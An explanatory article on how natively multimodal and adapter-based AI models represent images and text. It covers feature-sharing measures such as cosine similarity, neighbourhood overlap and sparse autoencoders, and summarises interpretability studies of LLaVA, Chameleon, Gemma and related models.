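# Natively multimodal and adapter-based models: how training affects the features that images and text share

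## What is the difference between a natively multimodal model and an adapter-based one?

A multimodal model is a neural network that works with more than one kind of data, most often images and text. Such a model can answer a question about a photograph, and some can also produce pictures. Most have a language model at their core, the kind of network behind chatbots, which learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Developers bring images into it in two main ways. In an adapter-based model, they take a language model already trained on text and attach a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers). In a natively multimodal model, the main network learns from images and text together from the start of its training.

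Models of both kinds can describe a photograph correctly, but they may work differently internally. A model that can identify a dog in a picture and use the word "dog" correctly might represent both in the same way, or it might have separate representations that lead to the same answers. The difference matters for interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, because researchers have learned a good deal about how language models represent concepts in text and want to know how much of it applies to pictures.

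### Tokens, layers and features

LLaVA and Chameleon, the standard examples of the two designs, are both transformers, the usual architecture for language models. A transformer processes tokens, which in text are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each vocabulary entry has its own vector, called an embedding, that the model learns during training. A sentence therefore enters the model as a sequence of vectors, one for each token.

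These vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It adds to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The smaller version of Chameleon has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position, according to Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*. Leaving out some normalisation, a layer updates the vector *x* at position *i* in two steps:

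*x_i* ← *x_i* + Attention(*x_1*, …, *x_i*)

*x_i* ← *x_i* + FFN(*x_i*)

Attention moves information between positions. For position *i*, it computes a weight for each position up to and including *i* and mixes in information from those positions according to the weights. The feed-forward network (FFN) then processes each position on its own. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token by converting the final position's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary.

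A vector of 4,096 numbers can hold many properties at once. A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors that represents one property of the input. Suppose the direction *d* represents "dog". The dot product *x_i* · *d* then measures how strongly that property is present at position *i*, and adding some of *d* to *x_i* should make dog-related words more likely in the output. A shared feature responds to the same concept in images and in text and has the same effect on the output in both cases. The second condition is needed because a direction could respond to dogs in pictures without any later layer using it.

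### A photograph in LLaVA

LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), uses three components to process an image with text, such as a photograph of a dog on a beach with the caption "A dog runs along the beach".

The photograph goes first to the vision encoder. LLaVA uses one from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. The encoder cuts the photograph into small square patches and returns a vector for each. Because CLIP learned from captions, these vectors already reflect what a caption might mention, such as a dog.

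A connector then maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's word-embedding space. In the original LLaVA, the connector is a single matrix *W*. The language model receives *H* = *WZ*, where *Z* is the encoder's output and each vector in *H* has the same length as a word embedding. In a follow-up, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and raised the input resolution to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides an image of that size into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, which gives 576 image tokens (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026).

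The last component is Vicuna, a language model already trained on text. It receives the image vectors and the embedded words of the user's request as one sequence, and the same attention and feed-forward networks process both from the first layer onwards. An image vector need not match any word in the vocabulary, because the connector can place it anywhere in the embedding space, including between words or far from all of them.

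In the first stage of LLaVA's training, only *W* changes. The model receives a photograph with a request to describe it briefly, and the correct answer is the photograph's caption. In the second stage, both *W* and the language model change. The encoder stays fixed in both stages. The training loss counts only the text of the answers, so LLaVA never has to predict any part of an image.

### The same photograph in Chameleon

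Chameleon, which Meta released in 2024, represents images in a form much closer to text. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which builds on Chameleon's design, describes an image tokeniser that converts a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 discrete tokens. Each token is one of 8,192 entries in a codebook, and those entries belong to the same 65,536-item vocabulary as the pieces of words.

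The tokeniser is itself a neural network, trained separately. *ANOLE* (Chern, Su and colleagues, 2024) explains how tokenisers of this type work: an encoder compresses the image into a set of vectors, and the tokeniser replaces each vector with the number of the nearest codebook entry. A decoder can turn the numbers back into a picture. *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) reports that Chameleon's codebook vectors have 256 dimensions and that Meta trained the tokeniser from scratch on licensed images. Such a tokeniser learns to rebuild pictures faithfully. On average, each code covers an area of 16 by 16 pixels. A code may capture a bit of brown fur or wet sand, but rebuilding the picture doesn't require it to record that the fur belongs to a dog.

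The transformer receives only the code numbers. It looks up an embedding for each, as it does for words, and these embeddings start out without meaning. The photograph and its caption form one sequence of 1,024 image codes followed by a handful of text tokens, and the model learns to predict each next token, including the image codes. Halfway through the beach picture, it has to predict the next piece of sand or sea. Chameleon was trained this way on about 10 trillion tokens of mixed data. The transformer itself has to learn that the codes together depict a dog, whereas in LLaVA the image encoder has done much of that work before the language model receives anything.

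### Four choices that the contrast runs together

LLaVA and Chameleon differ in at least four design choices, so comparing them cannot show which choice matters. Other models combine these choices differently.

One difference is where the modalities meet. In LLaVA, an image passes through a large separate network before it reaches the text, while in Chameleon, images and text share every layer of the transformer. Models can differ in this way even if images enter their training at the same point. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained one group of models in which image patches pass through a single linear layer into the main transformer, and another group with a CLIP-style vision encoder in front. All parts of both, including the vision encoder, were trained from scratch on images and text together, so a model can have a vision encoder and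 still be natively multimodal. With equal computing power, the two designs reached similar prediction error, with a slight advantage at small sizes for the models without an encoder. This comparison measured performance, so it doesn't show what features the models formed.

Models can also differ in when they start training on images. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model of the same name from a Swiss academic project. The team started with the model's predecessor, which had been trained on 15 trillion tokens of text alone. They added 131,072 image codes to the vocabulary, following Chameleon's approach, and continued training on text, images and audio, for about 4 trillion tokens in the case of the smaller model. Apertus 1.5 is neither natively multimodal nor adapter-based in the usual sense, because it learned language before images but has no internal vision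 encoder.

The ability to generate images does not show whether a model is natively multimodal. Janus, a small model that Serra and colleagues studied, starts from a pretrained language model and takes in pictures through a pretrained vision encoder, much as LLaVA does, but it also learned to generate images through a separate pathway. The models of Shukor and colleagues are natively multimodal but output only text. A released model may also lack an ability it learned in training. The public version of Chameleon does not produce images, although it learned to predict image codes. Chern and colleagues restored the ability with 5,859 images by adjusting only the part of the output layer that scores image codes, which has fewer than 40 million parameters. For questions about internal features, what a model learned in training matters more than what its released version can do, because training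 shaped the layers that the release left in place.

The remaining choice is whether image tokens carry meaning or only local appearance. This is separate from whether the tokens are discrete codes or continuous vectors. VILA-U, another model in the study by Serra and colleagues, converts images into discrete codes that carry meaning because it derives them from the features of a CLIP-like encoder. As Xu and colleagues note, Google's Gemma 4 12B has no encoder and projects raw image patches directly into the embedding space. Its tokens are therefore continuous but carry no more meaning than the pixels did.

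| Model | Where images meet text | When images enter training | Trained to generate images | What image tokens carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | After a vision encoder | After text | No | Meaning |
| Janus | After a vision encoder | After text | Yes | Meaning (for input images) |
| VILA-U | After a vision encoder | After text | Yes | Meaning |
| Shukor and colleagues, with encoder | After a vision encoder | From the start | No | Whatever the encoder learns |
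| Shukor and colleagues, without encoder | First layer | From the start | No | Local appearance |
| Chameleon | First layer | From the start | Yes | Local appearance |

Some of these choices are easier to isolate than others. Janus differs from LLaVA mainly in generating images, and the two designs of Shukor and colleagues differ mainly in where the modalities meet. The content of the image tokens is harder to isolate because something, usually a large pretrained encoder, has to compute the meaning before the tokens reach the transformer. VILA-U differs from Chameleon in its tokens, but also in starting from LLaMA-2, a language model trained on text.

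### Conflicting labels

Researchers have not settled on names for these designs, and the same term, especially "early fusion", can mean opposite things in two papers. Dong and Crisan (2025), in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, call LLaVA early fusion because image and text tokens form one sequence at the language model's input. They use "deep fusion" for designs in which image information enters at later layers through a separate attention mechanism. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, also call LLaVA early fusion, but they use "late fusion" for the designs that Dong and Crisan call deep. Shukor and colleagues use "late fusion" for connecting a vision encoder to a language model, and "early fusion" for models with no vision encoder. These uses differ because researchers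 disagree about whether the encoder counts as part of the model. In a design like LLaVA's, image and text are processed together from the language model's first layer, but that layer comes late in the system if the encoder is included.

Papers also disagree about what "native" means. Serra and colleagues reserve the term for models that were trained from scratch on both modalities, without a pretrained language model or a CLIP-style encoder, and that can generate images as well as text. Shukor and colleagues use "native" in their paper's title, but their models would not meet the last requirement. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, do not require image generation and treat the depth of fusion as independent of what a model can output. They exclude LLaVA but include Qwen2.5-VL, which has a vision encoder, as a "mid-fusion" model. They also classify Janus-Pro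 as native, while Serra and colleagues classify the closely related Janus as non-native.

From here on, a *natively multimodal* model is one whose main transformer was trained on images and text together from the start, whether or not it generates images. An *adapter-based* model is a vision encoder connected to a language model already trained on text. *Early fusion* describes only an architecture, in which image and text tokens enter one shared transformer at its first layer, with no large separate vision encoder. Chameleon is natively multimodal and early-fusion, LLaVA is neither, and Apertus 1.5 is early-fusion but not natively multimodal.

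### The question and two expectations

When a model processes text, a direction in its residual stream may represent a concept such as "dog". Is the same direction active at the image tokens of a dog photograph, and does it influence the output in the same way there? Does the answer depend on whether the model's main transformer was trained on images from the start?

Good performance, such as captioning the beach photograph well, does not show that a model uses the same features for images and text. Attention transforms information as it moves it between positions, so a model could keep one representation of dogs for image tokens and another for words, and convert between them whenever a text token uses information from the image.

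In theory, joint training should produce more sharing. If images and text shape the same weights from the beginning, a single dog feature that serves both is more economical than two, and neither modality has to fit into a structure built for the other. Lin and colleagues list a shared representation space for images and text as an expected advantage of Chameleon's design, but they did not measure it. Shukor and colleagues warn that starting from separately trained networks may introduce biases that keep a model from fully exploiting the connections between modalities. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models which receive images late come to rely on what they learned from language.

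There is an equally simple argument that native training leads to less sharing. In the first stage of LLaVA's training, the connector learns while the language model stays fixed. The error can fall only if the connector turns image vectors into something the language model can already use, which pushes them towards features made for text. The language model can adapt to images in the second stage, but it starts from that alignment. Chameleon's training does not apply this pressure. Its transformer can develop separate features for image codes, which may help because predicting the next patch of sand requires detail about texture and colour that is of little use for predicting words. Serra and colleagues make a version of this argument. They hypothesise that having to generate both kinds of token encourages separate pathways, that models derived from a language model keep an internal geometry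 aligned with text, and that low-level image codes widen the distance between the modalities.

The argument that natively multimodal models share more features between images and text rests almost entirely on when images enter training. The argument that they share fewer also draws on image generation and on what the tokens carry. Both could be partly right, since early training could make image and text features more alike while the other two factors make them less so. LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP and was trained on images with captions, so some of the agreement between pictures and words in LLaVA may have existed before the encoder was connected to the language model.

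## How can one tell whether images and text share a feature?

A model's features do not come with labels. Researchers record activations, the vectors in the residual stream, while a model processes pictures and sentences, and then look for signs that the same directions are at work in both. The simplest tool is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

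Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors. Serra and colleagues compared image and text activations at each layer and found cosines near 0 throughout Chameleon but about 0.5 in the late layers of a LLaVA model. This difference in raw cosine does not show that LLaVA shares more features.

### Two invented models

Suppose a model holds only three numbers at each position, and half of all photographs and half of all captions involve a dog. In the *shared-axis* model, the first number is 10 for every image, the second is 10 for every text, and a dog sets the third to 3 in both. In the *separate-axes* model, the first number is always 10. A dog sets the second number to 3 in images and the third to 3 in text.

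| | Shared axis | Separate axes |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | (10, 0, 3) | (10, 3, 0) |
| Dog caption | (0, 10, 3) | (10, 0, 3) |
| Cosine of dog photo and dog caption | 9/109 ≈ 0.08 | 100/109 ≈ 0.92 |
| Cosine of dog photo and a caption without a dog | 0 | 0.96 |
| Average image | (10, 0, 1.5) | (10, 1.5, 0) |
| Average text | (0, 10, 1.5) | (10, 0, 1.5) |
| Dog photo minus average image | (0, 0, 1.5) | (0, 1.5, 0) |
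| Dog caption minus average text | (0, 0, 1.5) | (0, 0, 1.5) |
| Cosine after subtraction | 1 | 0 |

Raw cosine ranks the two models in the wrong order because the large constant numbers, which are unrelated to dogs, dominate it. In the shared-axis model, these numbers create a modality gap, a separation between the regions of activation space that images and text occupy. (*TokenSwap* (2026) instead uses the term for the accuracy a model loses when pictures replace words in its prompt.) The modality offset is the difference between the average image activation and the average text activation at a layer, which is (10, −10, 0) here. Subtracting each modality's own average removes the offset, and the cosines then rank the models correctly.

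Another remedy is to compare matched pairs with unmatched ones. If a dog photo is closer to a dog caption than to other captions, the photo and the dog caption must share something about the content. The difference is 0.08 in the shared-axis model and −0.04 in the separate-axes model, so its sign correctly distinguishes the two. Its size is less informative. The first model shares the dog axis perfectly but scores only 0.08, because the constants still inflate the lengths of the vectors. Subtracting the constants raises the score to 2, the maximum. The choice of unmatched pairs also matters. If they differ from the matched pairs in many ways at once, such as indoor against outdoor scenes, a high score may have little to do with dogs.

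Subtracting averages removes only what is constant within a modality. It leaves properties such as blur or awkward cropping, which vary from picture to picture but never occur in text. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP and five similar models, which use separate encoders to map images and text into a common space. Shifting the image and text outputs so that their averages matched left them clearly distinguishable. When the researchers instead removed the features active in only one modality, the two distributions nearly merged, and the models could still match images with captions.

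### Clusters and neighbours

Cluster homogeneity tests for a modality gap without using angles. An algorithm groups nearby activations, and the score is the fraction of uncertainty about an activation's modality that disappears once its cluster is known. A score of 1 means that no cluster mixes images with text. The shared-axis model scores 1, while the separate-axes model scores 0.5 if identical vectors form a cluster, because photos without dogs have the same activations as captions without dogs. Like raw cosine, homogeneity depends on where image and text activations lie, and a model can keep them far apart while using one direction for dogs in both.

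Neighbourhood overlap ignores location altogether. For each of *n* examples, it takes the *k* nearest neighbours in one set of activations, *A_k*(*i*), and the *k* nearest in another, *B_k*(*i*), and counts how many they have in common:

*χ_k* = (1 / *nk*) Σ_i |*A_k*(*i*) ∩ *B_k*(*i*)|

The score ranges from 0 to 1. The second set can also be a reference outside the model. Serra and colleagues used *k* = 30 and, in one test, counted all images of the same animal as neighbours. With 100 images of each of 100 animals, chance agreement is about 0.01, so a high score means that a position in the model holds information about which animal the picture shows. When both sets come from the model, one from images and one from their captions, a high score means the examples have similar neighbours in both modalities, but the modalities may still use different directions. Distances among photos and distances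 among captions are identical in the two invented models, so neighbourhood overlap gives both models the same score.

The measure is also symmetric, so it cannot reveal that one modality holds finer distinctions than the other. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, expected such an asymmetry in models built on a language model, and therefore used information imbalance:

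Δ(image → text) = (2 / *N*²) Σ_i *r_i*

Here *N* is the number of examples. Each example *i* has a nearest neighbour among the image activations, and *r_i* is that neighbour's rank by distance from *i* among the text activations. Δ is close to 0 if image neighbours are also text neighbours, and about 1 if the two sets of activations are unrelated, because the average rank is then about *N*/2. Suppose the text activations distinguish breeds of dog while the image activations distinguish only dogs from cats. The nearest neighbour of a poodle caption is another poodle, which is also close by in the image activations, so Δ(text → image) is low. The nearest neighbour of a poodle photo may be any dog, which can be distant in the text activations, so Δ(image → text) is higher.

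How to interpret either measure depends on which token positions the activations come from. Palacios and colleagues asked the same question once with an image and once with a caption in its place, then compared the activations at the final token of each prompt. That token is text in both cases, and in the image prompt, attention has already brought it information from the image. Agreement there shows that the model ends up with similar representations of a pictured dog and a described dog, but the image tokens themselves might still represent dogs differently.

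A high similarity score can also come from something other than content. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the connector's output with noise of the same scale in 13 models. Accuracy fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, as expected when a model no longer receives image information. But scores on four standard measures of image–text similarity barely changed, and some were higher with noise. The paper attributes the similarity to the language model's weights, which process both image and text tokens and leave common patterns in them. Any image–text similarity score therefore needs a comparison with images that have no content.

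### Why a dictionary may list one concept twice

None of these measures identifies an individual feature. For that, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation *x* into a long code *z* in which nearly all numbers are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from it:

*z* = TopK(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*

TopK keeps the *K* largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each column of *W*_dec is a direction, and together the columns form a dictionary with many more entries than the activation has dimensions. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². If one entry is active for both dog photos and dog captions, this is evidence of a shared feature. Many entries respond to only one modality, even in CLIP-type models, whose training pulls each image towards its caption.

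One possible reason is that the model really uses different directions for images and text. If a concept has one direction of length 1 for each modality, with cosine *ρ* between them, a single entry halfway between the two misses a fraction (1 − *ρ*)/2 of the squared activation in each modality, which is a quarter when *ρ* is 0.5. Two entries miss nothing, and since training rewards only accurate reconstruction, it favours two whenever the dictionary has room. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified autoencoder and very sparse concepts. It also shows that a dictionary with too few entries merges directions that lie close together, whether or not they represent the same concept.

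But a dictionary can also split a concept that is not split in the model. Suppose an autoencoder can use only one entry at a time on the shared-axis model. It can then rebuild every activation exactly with four entries: one along (10, 0, 3) for dog photos, one along (0, 10, 3) for dog captions, one for all other photos and one for all other captions. No entry would stand for dogs in general, although the model has a dog axis. This particular problem disappears if the autoencoder subtracts a separate constant for each modality, as in Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*.

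Dhimoïla and colleagues tested for false splits with synthetic data whose true features they knew. When the shared concepts had exactly the same direction in both modalities, a standard autoencoder recovered their pattern of use poorly, with a matching score of 0.29. Adding a small reward for giving paired images and texts similar codes raised the score to 0.52. When the true directions differed, both versions scored about 0.82, so the reward did not produce false sharing. However, an ordinary joint dictionary did well on Lee and colleagues' synthetic data even when the directions coincided.

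Real activations give similar evidence. Kaushik and colleagues used dictionary codes from CLIP to classify small photographs by comparing each image with the names of ten categories. CLIP's own outputs gave 92% accuracy, codes from a standard autoencoder gave 66%, and codes from an autoencoder trained to use the same entries for paired images and texts gave 84%. CLIP was the same in every case, so the standard dictionary had lost agreement between images and text that was present in the model. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes a different remedy, in which the autoencoder picks entries one at a time, each explaining what the previous ones left over. A zebra photo and a zebra caption may then start with entries specific to their modality and continue with shared ones.

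Kaushik and colleagues also proved that if paired images and texts have similar activations, a dictionary that splits them completely can always be replaced by one that gives every pair overlapping codes. But the replacement may need an additional entry for every pair, so the theorem does not guarantee that the new entries stand for recognisable concepts.

### Two studies of the split

Lee and colleagues tested whether the directions themselves differ. They trained one autoencoder on image outputs and another on text outputs from CLIP-type models, so that the modalities did not compete for entries. They selected 65 object categories from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs with labelled objects. For each category, they picked the image entry that best distinguished photos containing the object and, independently, the text entry that best distinguished captions mentioning it. The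 cosine distance between the two directions (1 minus their cosine) averaged 0.511.

Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points also disagree somewhat. Among entries that tended to be active together, the average distance was 0.168 between two image dictionaries and 0.170 between two text dictionaries, compared with 0.560 between image and text. Random variation in training therefore explains only part of the difference between image and text. But the distance between image and text fell to 0.27 when the comparison included only entries in the most stable 5% of both dictionaries. So much of the 0.56 average comes from entries that the autoencoders do not learn consistently, and 0.27 is probably a better guide to how far CLIP-type models separate the image and text versions of a concept that both dictionaries capture reliably.

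The team also matched image entries with text entries by how often they were active on paired inputs. This matching paired the independently chosen entries for 29 of the 65 categories. In a joint dictionary, the same entry was best for both images and text in 16 categories. Corresponding features evidently exist, and forcing them into one dictionary can hide them.

Lee and colleagues prove that if paired images and texts are not perfectly aligned, at least one concept must have different directions in the two modalities. This can be true even when images and text share a direction for dogs, as in the shared-axis model, where the "concept" that differs is the constant marking an input as image or text.

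In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) examined the residual stream of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an adapter-based model, at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20. They trained joint dictionaries on image and text tokens, with up to 256 entries active per token. For each entry, one AI model described the image regions that activated it most strongly. A second model summarised these descriptions, separately summarised the text that activated the entry, and judged whether the two summaries agreed.

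Liao and colleagues compared a standard autoencoder with a "structured" one. The structured version groups neighbouring image patches into regions and penalises entries that are active across many regions, so that an entry for a park bench does not also respond to the grass. The penalty applies only to image tokens. The last column of the table below gives the product of the two rates they report.

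| Layer | Dictionary | Entries with a theme in both modalities | Of these, themes agree | Entries with one theme for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Standard | 77% | 29% | 23% |
| 5 | Structured | 72% | 34% | 24% |
| 10 | Standard | 77% | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | Structured | 48% | 37% | 18% |
| 15 | Standard | 68% | 32% | 22% |
| 15 | Structured | 40% | 35% | 14% |
| 20 | Standard | 66% | 31% | 20% |
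| 20 | Structured | 55% | 32% | 18% |

Most standard dictionary entries respond to both images and text, but fewer than a third of those have the same meaning in both. Counting every entry that responds to both as shared would therefore overstate sharing about threefold. The two meanings can be unrelated. For example, one entry in a structured dictionary responds to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. With structured training, a larger proportion of the entries that responded to both modalities had matching meanings. But there were so many fewer of these entries that the share of all entries with matching meanings fell at three of the four layers. These rates depend on AI-written summaries, which may miss a common theme in small or fragmented image regions.

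In CLIP-type models, the split between image and text features comes partly from the model and partly from the dictionary. The model's image and text directions for a concept differ by more than chance variation between dictionaries explains, and standard autoencoders exaggerate the separation. For Qwen2.5-VL, the source of the split is still an open question. At layer 15, changing how the dictionary was trained cut the proportion of two-modality entries from 68% to 40% while the model stayed the same, so neither figure can be treated as a property of the model. Neither study included a natively multimodal model.

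### Changing activations to see what they do

A shared feature must also have the same effect on the output in both modalities, and only an intervention can show that. Attention knockout is an intervention that stops chosen tokens from attending to others, for example by setting the attention scores from text tokens to image tokens to minus infinity. If the model's answers get worse, they depended on information passing between those tokens. Knockout shows where information travels but not how the model represents it.

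Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another, for example from a run on a cat photo into a run on a dog photo. Serra and colleagues scored the result by taking the smaller of each possible next token's probabilities in the patched run and the cat run, then adding these up over all tokens. A score of 1 means that the patched model gives every next token the same probability as in the cat run. But the copied vector contains all the information the model had at that position, so a high score does not show that a cat feature alone produced the match.

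A stricter test would take a direction found in text alone, such as one for dogs, and change only that direction at image tokens. If images and text share the feature, adding the direction to a photo without a dog should make the model more likely to mention one, and removing it from a dog photo should make the model less likely to. The test needs both steps because later layers in the separate-axes model might respond to the text axis wherever it appears. Adding it to an image could then produce the word "dog" even though real dog photos never use that axis. Removing it from a dog photo would change nothing, which would show that the feature isn't shared.

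Interventions can also do damage unrelated to the feature. When Palacios and colleagues disabled image processing in only some layers, performance was sometimes worse than with no image at all. Researchers can estimate this damage by changing a random direction by the same amount.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A comparison of two differently trained models must use the same photographs and captions, and concepts that both models can recognise. It must also use the same kind of position in both models, either image tokens or the final text token, and layers at a similar relative depth. Researchers must subtract each model's own image and text averages before computing cosine similarity, and each score needs its own baselines from unmatched pairs and contentless images.

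Dictionaries need particular care because their features depend heavily on how they are trained. Both models should get the same type of autoencoder, with the same number of active entries and a dictionary size proportional to the activation width. The balance of image and text tokens should match too. An image takes up nearly twice as many tokens in Chameleon as in LLaVA-1.5, so the same captioned photographs would give Chameleon's dictionary a larger share of image data. The autoencoders should reconstruct image and text activations about equally well in both models. Repeating the training from several random starting points, as Lee and colleagues did, shows how much disagreement to expect within a single modality.

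If all these conditions were met, they would establish that two models share features to different degrees. To attribute the difference to when images entered training, one would also need to compare models that are the same size, were trained on the same data and are alike in their other design choices.

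## How do images come to use the features of a language model trained on text?

An adapter-based model has a full set of text features before it processes its first image. The simplest account of how it handles images is that the connector learns to translate them into directions the language model already has, so that a picture of a dog activates the same feature as the word "dog". Researchers have tested this account on models whose language model is frozen during image training and on models whose language model also learns from images.

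### When the language model cannot change

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) froze CLIP's vision encoder and Gemma-2-2b-it, a small 26-layer language model from Google. They trained only the connector between them, a single matrix, first on captioned images and then on questions with answers. The model turns each picture into 256 image tokens. It works, but less well than LLaVA-1.5, whose language model is also trained on images. On GQA, a benchmark of questions about objects in photographs and how they relate, it scored 39.6%, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5.

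If the language model is frozen, every layer that processes the image tokens got its weights from text, so an image can affect the answer only through computations that the model learned for text. But a photo of a dog need not activate the feature that text about dogs activates, because the frozen layers may also respond in useful ways to image vectors unlike any that text produces.

A frozen language model also lets researchers use existing tools. Google had released sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2, trained on text, and these dictionaries still describe the model's features because its weights are the same. Venhoff and colleagues applied them to the image tokens and computed two averages at each layer *ℓ*:

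*E_ℓ* = (1 / *N*) Σ_i ‖*v_i* − SAE_ℓ(*v_i*)‖²

*S_ℓ* = (1 / *Nd*) Σ_i (number of entries active for *v_i*)

Here *v_i* is the activation at image token *i*, *N* is the number of image tokens and *d* is the number of dictionary entries. *E* is the reconstruction error and *S* is the fraction of the dictionary in use. If image tokens consist of text features, a text dictionary should reconstruct them about as accurately as it reconstructs words, and with about as few entries. If they don't, it has to combine many entries that fit badly, and still misses part of the activation. For comparison, the team ran a text-only version of each example, in which a written statement of the answer replaced the picture.

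In the early layers, the image tokens had high error and activated many entries. Both measures fell with depth and levelled off around layer 18. The team also took the three entries that an image activated most strongly, excluding entries that respond to almost anything, and asked GPT-4o whether the published description of any of them strongly matched something in the picture. The match rate rose steeply in the middle layers and also levelled off around layer 18.

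The third measure is necessary because the first two can understate or overstate how much images and text share, as the two invented models show. In the shared-axis model, a dog photo is (10, 0, 3), and no text uses the first number. A text dictionary can at best rebuild the 3, which stands for the dog. Missing the 10 leaves a squared error of 100 out of a squared length of 109, even though images and text share the dog feature perfectly. In the separate-axes model, a dog photo is (10, 3, 0). The text dictionary rebuilds the 10 but misses the 3, so the squared error is only 9, even though all the information about the dog is lost.

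The high error in Gemma's early layers may therefore come from a modality offset, with shared concepts already present. The low error in later layers does not rule out visual features without a text counterpart, provided they are small. The match rate does not rule them out either, because a photo can activate a text feature for dogs while directions outside the dictionary represent the animal's posture or the exact pattern of its coat.

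### Gemma, Llama and the choice of measure

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the experiment with three frozen language models and three vision encoders. Image tokens again approached text features in the later layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but not in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the error stayed high in every layer, the image tokens kept activating many entries at once, and the match rate remained low. Training a connector therefore does not produce late alignment in every frozen language model.

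The Llama model nevertheless answered questions about pictures about as well as Gemma-2-2B. With the same vision encoder, it scored 41.0% on GQA, compared with 43.5% for Gemma-2-2B. Both scored 76.6% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a photograph. So either a language model can answer these questions using image tokens that do not resemble text, or the Llama dictionaries fail to detect a resemblance that exists. The Gemma and Llama dictionaries come from different projects, and they may differ in how well they handle activations unlike those they were trained on.

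Results from a method that needs no dictionary support the second possibility. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran about three million short image captions through a language model and stored each word's activations at eight layers. They then found the stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to each image token. For a patch showing a building, for example, the closest match was the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. They used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five closest words fitted the picture.

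Krojer and colleagues trained connectors between three vision encoders and three frozen language models. One of the language models, Llama 3 8B, is closely related to the model that failed to align in the dictionary test. In all nine combinations, most image tokens had a fitting text neighbour at every layer. Across these and six other models, an average of 68% of image tokens had one. Comparing image tokens with the model's input vocabulary gave 32%, and decoding them with its output layer gave 24%. The standard was lenient, since GPT-5 also accepted words for related ideas or for things elsewhere in the picture. The 68% is therefore better evidence that image tokens lie near text on the same subject than that they share precise features with it.

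The neighbours often came from a different layer. Image tokens in the early layers were most similar to text from the middle of the network, around layers 8 to 16. This could partly explain why dictionaries detect alignment so late in the network. A dictionary for layer 2 contains the features that text has at layer 2, where a language model is still combining pieces of words into whole words. If an image token has a feature typical of layer 12, that feature won't match the layer 2 dictionary, even if the language model can use it. This is probably not the full explanation, because Gemma's image tokens converge at about 70% of the network's depth, while the neighbours come from 25% to 55%.

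Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, found agreement between text and images even in the first layer. They took the activation of a word such as "Jupiter" in Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Starting from a grey image, they adjusted the pixels until the activation of the image tokens, after subtracting the activation for plain grey, pointed in the same direction as the word. They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the adjustment, what the picture showed. Given the category as a hint, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals made from layer 1, about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. Without the hint, it reliably recognised only animals.

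Both subtractions remove constants like the ones that inflate the error in the shared-axis model, so this result is compatible with high reconstruction error in early layers. A recognisable picture is good evidence that the word and the image share a direction, but an unrecognisable one proves little because the search over pixels may have failed. Unlike the language models in the two dictionary studies, Gemma 3 was trained on image tokens alongside text, with only its vision encoder frozen, so its early agreement may come from that training and not from the connector alone.

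### Training the connector to use text features

Kravets and colleagues also tested whether a connector can be made to produce text features from the start. Their method, VISTA, adds the reconstruction error of the text dictionaries to the usual training loss:

*L* = *L*_text + (1 / |*M*|) Σ_{ℓ ∈ M} ‖*v_ℓ* − SAE_ℓ(*v_ℓ*)‖²

*L*_text is the ordinary error in predicting the answer, *v_ℓ* is an image token's activation at layer *ℓ*, and *M* is the set of layers where the penalty applies, here the first five. The vision encoder and language model stay frozen, so the connector can reduce the penalty only by producing image tokens whose activations can be rebuilt from text features.

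This training aimed directly for low reconstruction error, so achieving it tells us little. The match rate was not a target, but it roughly tripled on average across the layers of Gemma-2-2B and rose to about the same level in Llama. The improvement also carried over to unfamiliar kinds of images. The match rate was 0.63 on images like those in training and 0.58 on a set that included sketches, paintings and clip art.

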